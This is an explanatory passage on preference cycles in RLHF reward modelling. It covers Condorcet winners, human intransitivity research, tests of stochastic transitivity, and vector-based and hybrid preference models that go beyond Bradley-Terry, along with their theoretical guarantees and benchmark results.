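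The switch is sudden because there is no KL penalty. With a penalty of β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the RLHF policy would produce the three responses about 38%, 29% and 33% of the time in the first population, and about 25%, 43% and 33% in the second.

The equilibrium can also switch suddenly. With only two responses and no penalty, the equilibrium policy always produces the one that 51% of annotators prefer. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, without ties or penalties, the policy always produces a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. In one of their examples, responses 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, but response 4 beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. The policy always produces response 4 and never the responses that minorities of 47% to 49% prefer to it.

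When the equilibrium is a mixture, a response can lose probability as the group that favours it grows. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. As group 1 grows from 32% to 36% in the table, response 2, which it favours, falls from 34% to 32%. The lost probability goes to response 3, because more of it is needed to counter response 2.

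Some people would still prefer a single answer. A user receives only one response, and in the two-thirds cycle there is always another response that most people would prefer to it. Two people who ask about the same tax rule may reasonably expect the same answer, and developers can check a fixed answer more easily than a mixture. A sudden switch may also do little harm, because the responses can be almost equally popular. In the first population above, each response's average win rate against the other two is between 49.5% and 50.5%. As with preference matching, a mixture will include wrong answers if people disagree because of factual mistakes.

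### Cycles in one person's choices

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that individuals' choices could cycle. He argued that some people ignore small differences in one attribute and decide by another. Suppose gamble A pays $5.00 with probability 30%, B pays $4.75 with probability 35%, and C pays $4.50 with probability 40%. Someone who ignores a difference of 5 percentage points but not one of 10 chooses A over B and B over C for the larger prize, but C over A for the better odds. An annotator's preferences could cycle in the same way among three answers if each were slightly better written and slightly less accurate than the next.

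Ranyard and Taylor report in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported Tversky, but later research cast doubt on the evidence from gambles. People don't always make the same choice twice, so Tversky looked for cycles in each person's most frequent choices. Such cycles would violate weak stochastic transitivity.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that such a violation doesn't show that a person's preferences are intransitive. Someone might rank the options consistently at every moment but change that ranking from one occasion to the next. Their choices over time would then resemble the votes of several consistent people, which can form a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, using a model in which each choice comes from some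 strict ranking. Many of the studies designed to produce intransitive choices were consistent with this model.

If the three probabilities around a cycle sum to more than 2, no mixture of transitive rankings can explain the choices. For example, someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 80% of the time each has a sum of 2.4. Tversky's data stay within the limit, but this doesn't prove that his participants were transitive. Someone who follows a cycle half the time and its reverse the other half would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time, and the sum would be only 1.5.

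A BT reward model can't fit a preference cycle, whatever its cause. A person whose shifting rankings produce a two-thirds cycle violates BT, as does someone who uses Tversky's rule. But the cause matters to developers who want to know what the person would endorse on reflection.

### How often a group produces cycles

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume that at least three annotators each have a strict ranking of all n responses. The probability of at least one majority cycle is then at least

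1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. They prove this under two alternative assumptions about where the rankings come from. One is that every ranking is equally likely, which social choice theorists call impartial culture. The other is a Luce model of rankings, in which an annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to its strength, then picks from the remaining responses in the same way until none are left. The strengths must stay between fixed limits as n grows, and the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

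The probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of responses grows, because separate triples of responses have independent chances of forming one. Suppose there are three annotators and all rankings are equally likely. For three responses, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate triples, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 44%. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7%. The chance that any particular triple forms a cycle is still 5.6%, so finding one cycle among hundreds of responses doesn't mean that a reward model gets most comparisons wrong.

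The Luce version also has a more basic limitation as an argument against BT, because its cycles come from taking a majority vote among a limited number of annotators. When annotators draw their rankings from a Luce model, the probability that one ranks y above y' follows the BT formula exactly, so majorities in the whole population agree with the scores.

For example, if three responses have strengths 4, 2 and 1, three annotators produce a majority cycle 2.5% of the time, but 101 annotators do so well under 0.1% of the time. More annotators would remove these cycles, but not the two-thirds cycle in a population that really is divided that way.

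The same limitation applies to their result that the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as 1/√n with three annotators, and almost as fast as 1/n with many. Across the whole Luce population, though, the strongest response beats every other by majority unless another is equally strong. A game based on the population's probabilities and played without a penalty would therefore end in a single response.

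They also estimate that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produce a preference cycle. This estimate treats every division as equally likely, so determining whether real annotators are divided in one of those ways would require data on their preferences.

### What a sound test requires

Cycles in raw labels can arise by chance, so counting them is not enough to show that the underlying preferences are cyclic. If three responses are equally good and each pair gets one label, the labels will form a cycle a quarter of the time. Taking the majority of many labels for each pair doesn't solve the problem, because the majority between two equally good responses is still as likely to favour one as the other.

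More labels help distinguish real cycles from chance ones if researchers measure the size of the majorities. With 25 labels per pair, three equally good responses will about 1.9% of the time produce a cycle in which every majority is at least 60%. With 100 labels per pair, this happens about 0.005% of the time. Researchers who search many triples must also account for how many they searched, since 1,000 triples with 25 labels per pair would give about 19 such cycles by chance.

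A sound test therefore needs repeated labels on all three pairs in a triple, and an estimate of how large a violation sampling noise alone would produce. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, provide a useful model. They test strong stochastic transitivity, under which a must beat c by at least the larger of a's majority over b and b's over c. The test has four steps:

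1. Rank the items by average win rate, and measure how far each triple falls short of the condition.
2. Fit a rising curve that predicts each preference probability from the difference between two items' average win rates.
3. Draw 1,000 artificial datasets from the fitted probabilities, with the same number of comparisons for each pair as in the real data.
4. Compare the average shortfall in the real data with its distribution in the artificial data.

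The test allows any rising curve, not just a logistic one. It uses differences in average win rate to approximate differences in score, which works best when the scores are close together. The researchers also repeated the test separately for each prompt wording and order of presentation, because combining those conditions could create violations.

Seven language models failed a test of strong stochastic transitivity, even within fixed conditions. The models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives, with 50 items in each task. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But a model can fail the test without having a cycle, because preferences that violate strong stochastic transitivity can still give a consistent majority ranking.

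These results concern the language models' choices and don't show that people's preferences violate the condition, since the table of test results has no row for humans. The violations on factual questions also show that inconsistency need not reflect competing values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B was inconsistent about Denver's population, and 13.8% of the triples that included Denver violated the condition, compared with 5.7% overall.

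### The evidence on people's choices

Several studies report how often AI judges' choices form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge. A judge that followed BT exactly, with preference probabilities of 75%, 75% and 90%, would produce a cycle in 11% of triples. Cyclic preferences therefore cannot be told apart from noise using these rates without repeated judgements, and in either case the rates are weak evidence about people.

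Human votes on Chatbot Arena provide some evidence against giving each chatbot a single score. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests this assumption by checking whether the noise in a comparison depends on how similar the two models' answers are, as in the earlier example of a corrected typo. It finds such an effect, which the timing of model launches does not seem to explain, and cites a 2026 study by Xing that also found violations in Arena votes. But noise that varies between pairs can violate BT without creating any cycles. These tests also score chatbots, each of which writes many different responses.

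*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) counts cyclic triples in data on human preferences in elections and over jokes, and fits models that can represent them. In the most cyclic triple predicted by the fitted models, each option beat the next with a majority of at least 59%. Many of the departures from Thurstone's model in these data did not involve cycles.

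Chawla and colleagues also analysed votes on moral dilemmas about which pedestrian a self-driving car should sacrifice. They fitted a mixture of BT models, each with its own scores. The largest component, at 59%, represented a preference for sparing children and pregnant women, while another, at 26%, represented a preference for sparing lawful and high-status people such as doctors and executives. Such a division could produce majority cycles, but it doesn't show that any occurred.

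Direct tests for preference cycles in people's comparisons of language-model responses are scarce. None of the studies discussed here collected repeated human labels on all three pairs of responses to the same prompt and compared the resulting cycles with sampling noise. New statistical tools are available, including *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026). The main obstacle is the lack of suitable data, though collecting it would not be prohibitively expensive. The number of human judgements that *Artificial Hivemind* collected on pairs of answers would be enough to cover every pair in about 166 triples, with 25 judgements per pair.

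### Replacing the score with a vector

A pairwise preference model can represent cycles because it takes both responses as input together. But to compare 100 responses, it has to process 4,950 pairs, and its prediction can change with the order of the responses in a pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general preference model (GPM) that avoids both problems by giving each response a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single score.

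In the smallest version, each response has two numbers, so it can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a page. If y has the vector (a, b) and y' has (a', b'), the log-odds that y beats y' are

s(y, y') = ab' − ba'

Swapping the responses reverses the formula's sign, a property called skew-symmetry. The two preference probabilities therefore add to 1, and a response beats an identical copy of itself half the time. The formula equals the product of the arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from y to y'. Response y is more likely to win if the arrow for y' is less than half a turn anticlockwise from the arrow for y.

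A model can represent each response as a two-dimensional vector and set the log-odds that (a, b) beats (c, d) to ad − bc. Three vectors of equal length, spaced a third of a turn apart, then form a preference cycle. If each has a length of about 0.89, the log-odds of each response beating the next one counterclockwise are about 0.69, which is a probability of 2/3. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the second coordinate is the same constant for every response. With vectors (r, 1) and (r', 1), the log-odds reduce to r − r'.

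Larger versions use several pairs of numbers and add up the results. The language model computes the weight of each pair from the prompt. With enough numbers, these versions can represent any set of preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Processing 100 responses still takes only 100 runs of the language model, because comparing the resulting numbers takes only simple arithmetic.

This flexibility lets a GPM predict patterns that consistent people cannot produce, such as a cycle in which each response beats the next 90% of the time. The limit for a population of people with strict rankings is two thirds. A mixture of BT models like the one Chawla and colleagues used stays within that limit, because each component's predictions could come from a population with changing rankings. The mixture also shows which sets of scores might explain the disagreement, while a GPM predicts only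 the combined result.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Arrows on a page cannot represent both a cycle and a response that beats every member of it. For one response to beat the three others, their arrows must all lie within half a turn anticlockwise of its own. Arrows within the same half turn have a consistent ranking, so they can't form a cycle. The smallest GPM therefore cannot represent the four-response example from Liu, Long and colleagues, although the example has an obvious best answer.

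Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that larger vectors can represent some such cases, but that no fixed vector size works for every possible cycle. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary BT score to the vector formula:

s(y, y') = r(y) − r(y') + cyclic part

When each response has both a score r and a vector, a response that beats all the others can have a high score while the vectors represent the cycle among the rest. If each vector has 2d numbers, the network produces 2d + 1 numbers per response, so the computation still grows in proportion to the number of responses.

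The split follows from a general result about games. For a finite set of responses with equal weight, the transitive score of each response is its average log-odds against the whole set, counting zero against itself. The cyclic part is whatever remains. Take the earlier triple in which a beats b 75% of the time, b beats c 75% and a beats c 80%:

| Pair | Log-odds | Difference in transitive score | Cyclic part |
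|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| b over c | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| a over c | 1.39 | 1.66 | −0.27 |

The cyclic part favours a over b, b over c and c over a, even though the majorities rank the responses in the order a, b, c. It measures how far the triple is from the Bradley-Terry model, so a cyclic part in a fitted model is not evidence of a majority cycle.

Huang and colleagues also use the split in training. Their algorithm, DSPPO, starts with a mostly transitive preference signal and gradually adds the cyclic part, so that the policy learns the general ranking before the finer interactions.

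### Guarantees for bilinear models

A GPM is a bilinear model, meaning that the log-odds are linear in each response's vector when the other is fixed. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study how quickly an algorithm can learn the equilibrium of a game with such preferences. They assume that each response has d known features, listed in a vector φ, and set

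P(y ≻ y') = σ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y'))

where Θ is an unknown skew-symmetric matrix. Their theory also covers some other S-shaped curves. In each round, the algorithm chooses two responses, observes which one an annotator prefers, and updates its estimate of Θ.

The measure of a policy is its shortfall, the amount by which its penalised payoff against its strongest opponent falls below one half. If the algorithm plays the equilibrium of its estimated game, this shortfall is at most proportional to the squared error of the estimate. Earlier proofs of fast learning relied on the exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, but the new result applies to any strongly convex penalty, including KL.

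For the algorithm that always plays the estimated equilibrium, the total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than d⁴(log T)²/τ, apart from smaller logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on how well the available responses cover the feature space. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, which makes d⁴ about 3 × 10¹⁴ and the bound too loose to be useful. Another algorithm explores first and then commits to a policy. Its bound depends on the rank of Θ, roughly the number of independent ways preferences can cycle or rank responses, but grows with √T. Both guarantees assume that the features are known and that the available responses vary in every relevant direction.

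### Gains over Bradley-Terry

Zhang and colleagues built sets of 216 to 363 cyclic preferences from ratings in UltraFeedback, which scores responses separately on attributes such as honesty and helpfulness. GPM predicted these preferences almost perfectly, while BT did no better than guessing. Ratings on one attribute always give a consistent ranking, so a cycle can appear only if different attributes decide different comparisons. The test therefore shows that GPM can learn constructed cycles, but not that annotators' overall preferences contain cycles. Huang and colleagues also built their cyclic data from UltraFeedback, and found that the hybrid model learned mixtures of rankings and cycles faster and more accurately than GPM.

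On ordinary benchmarks, the reported gains are harder to attribute to cycles. Zhang and colleagues report that GPM consistently beat BT on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers good responses to bad ones. Huang and colleagues report that their hybrid model beat both BT and GPM on its successor, RewardBench 2, with a gain of 1.23% when all three used Gemma-2B-it, a 2-billion-parameter language model. The hybrid model did especially well on the part of the benchmark that involves ties.

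These benchmarks measure whether a model ranks known good responses above known bad ones. A model that gives each response a single score could do that perfectly, so a high result doesn't require representing cycles. The gains may instead come from using more numbers per response, from weighting those numbers according to the prompt, or from easier training.

Results after policy training are also difficult to interpret. Huang and colleagues' best policy, trained with a hybrid preference model based on Gemma-2B-it, reached a length-adjusted win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 46.8% on Arena-Hard, another automated benchmark. It beat policies trained using SPPO with BT or GPM preferences, but the comparison changed both the preference model and the training algorithm. Many preference datasets also have only one pair of responses per prompt, so a model has to infer any cycles from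 comparisons on other prompts. Checking whether it has inferred them correctly would require repeated human labels for all three pairs in each triple of responses.
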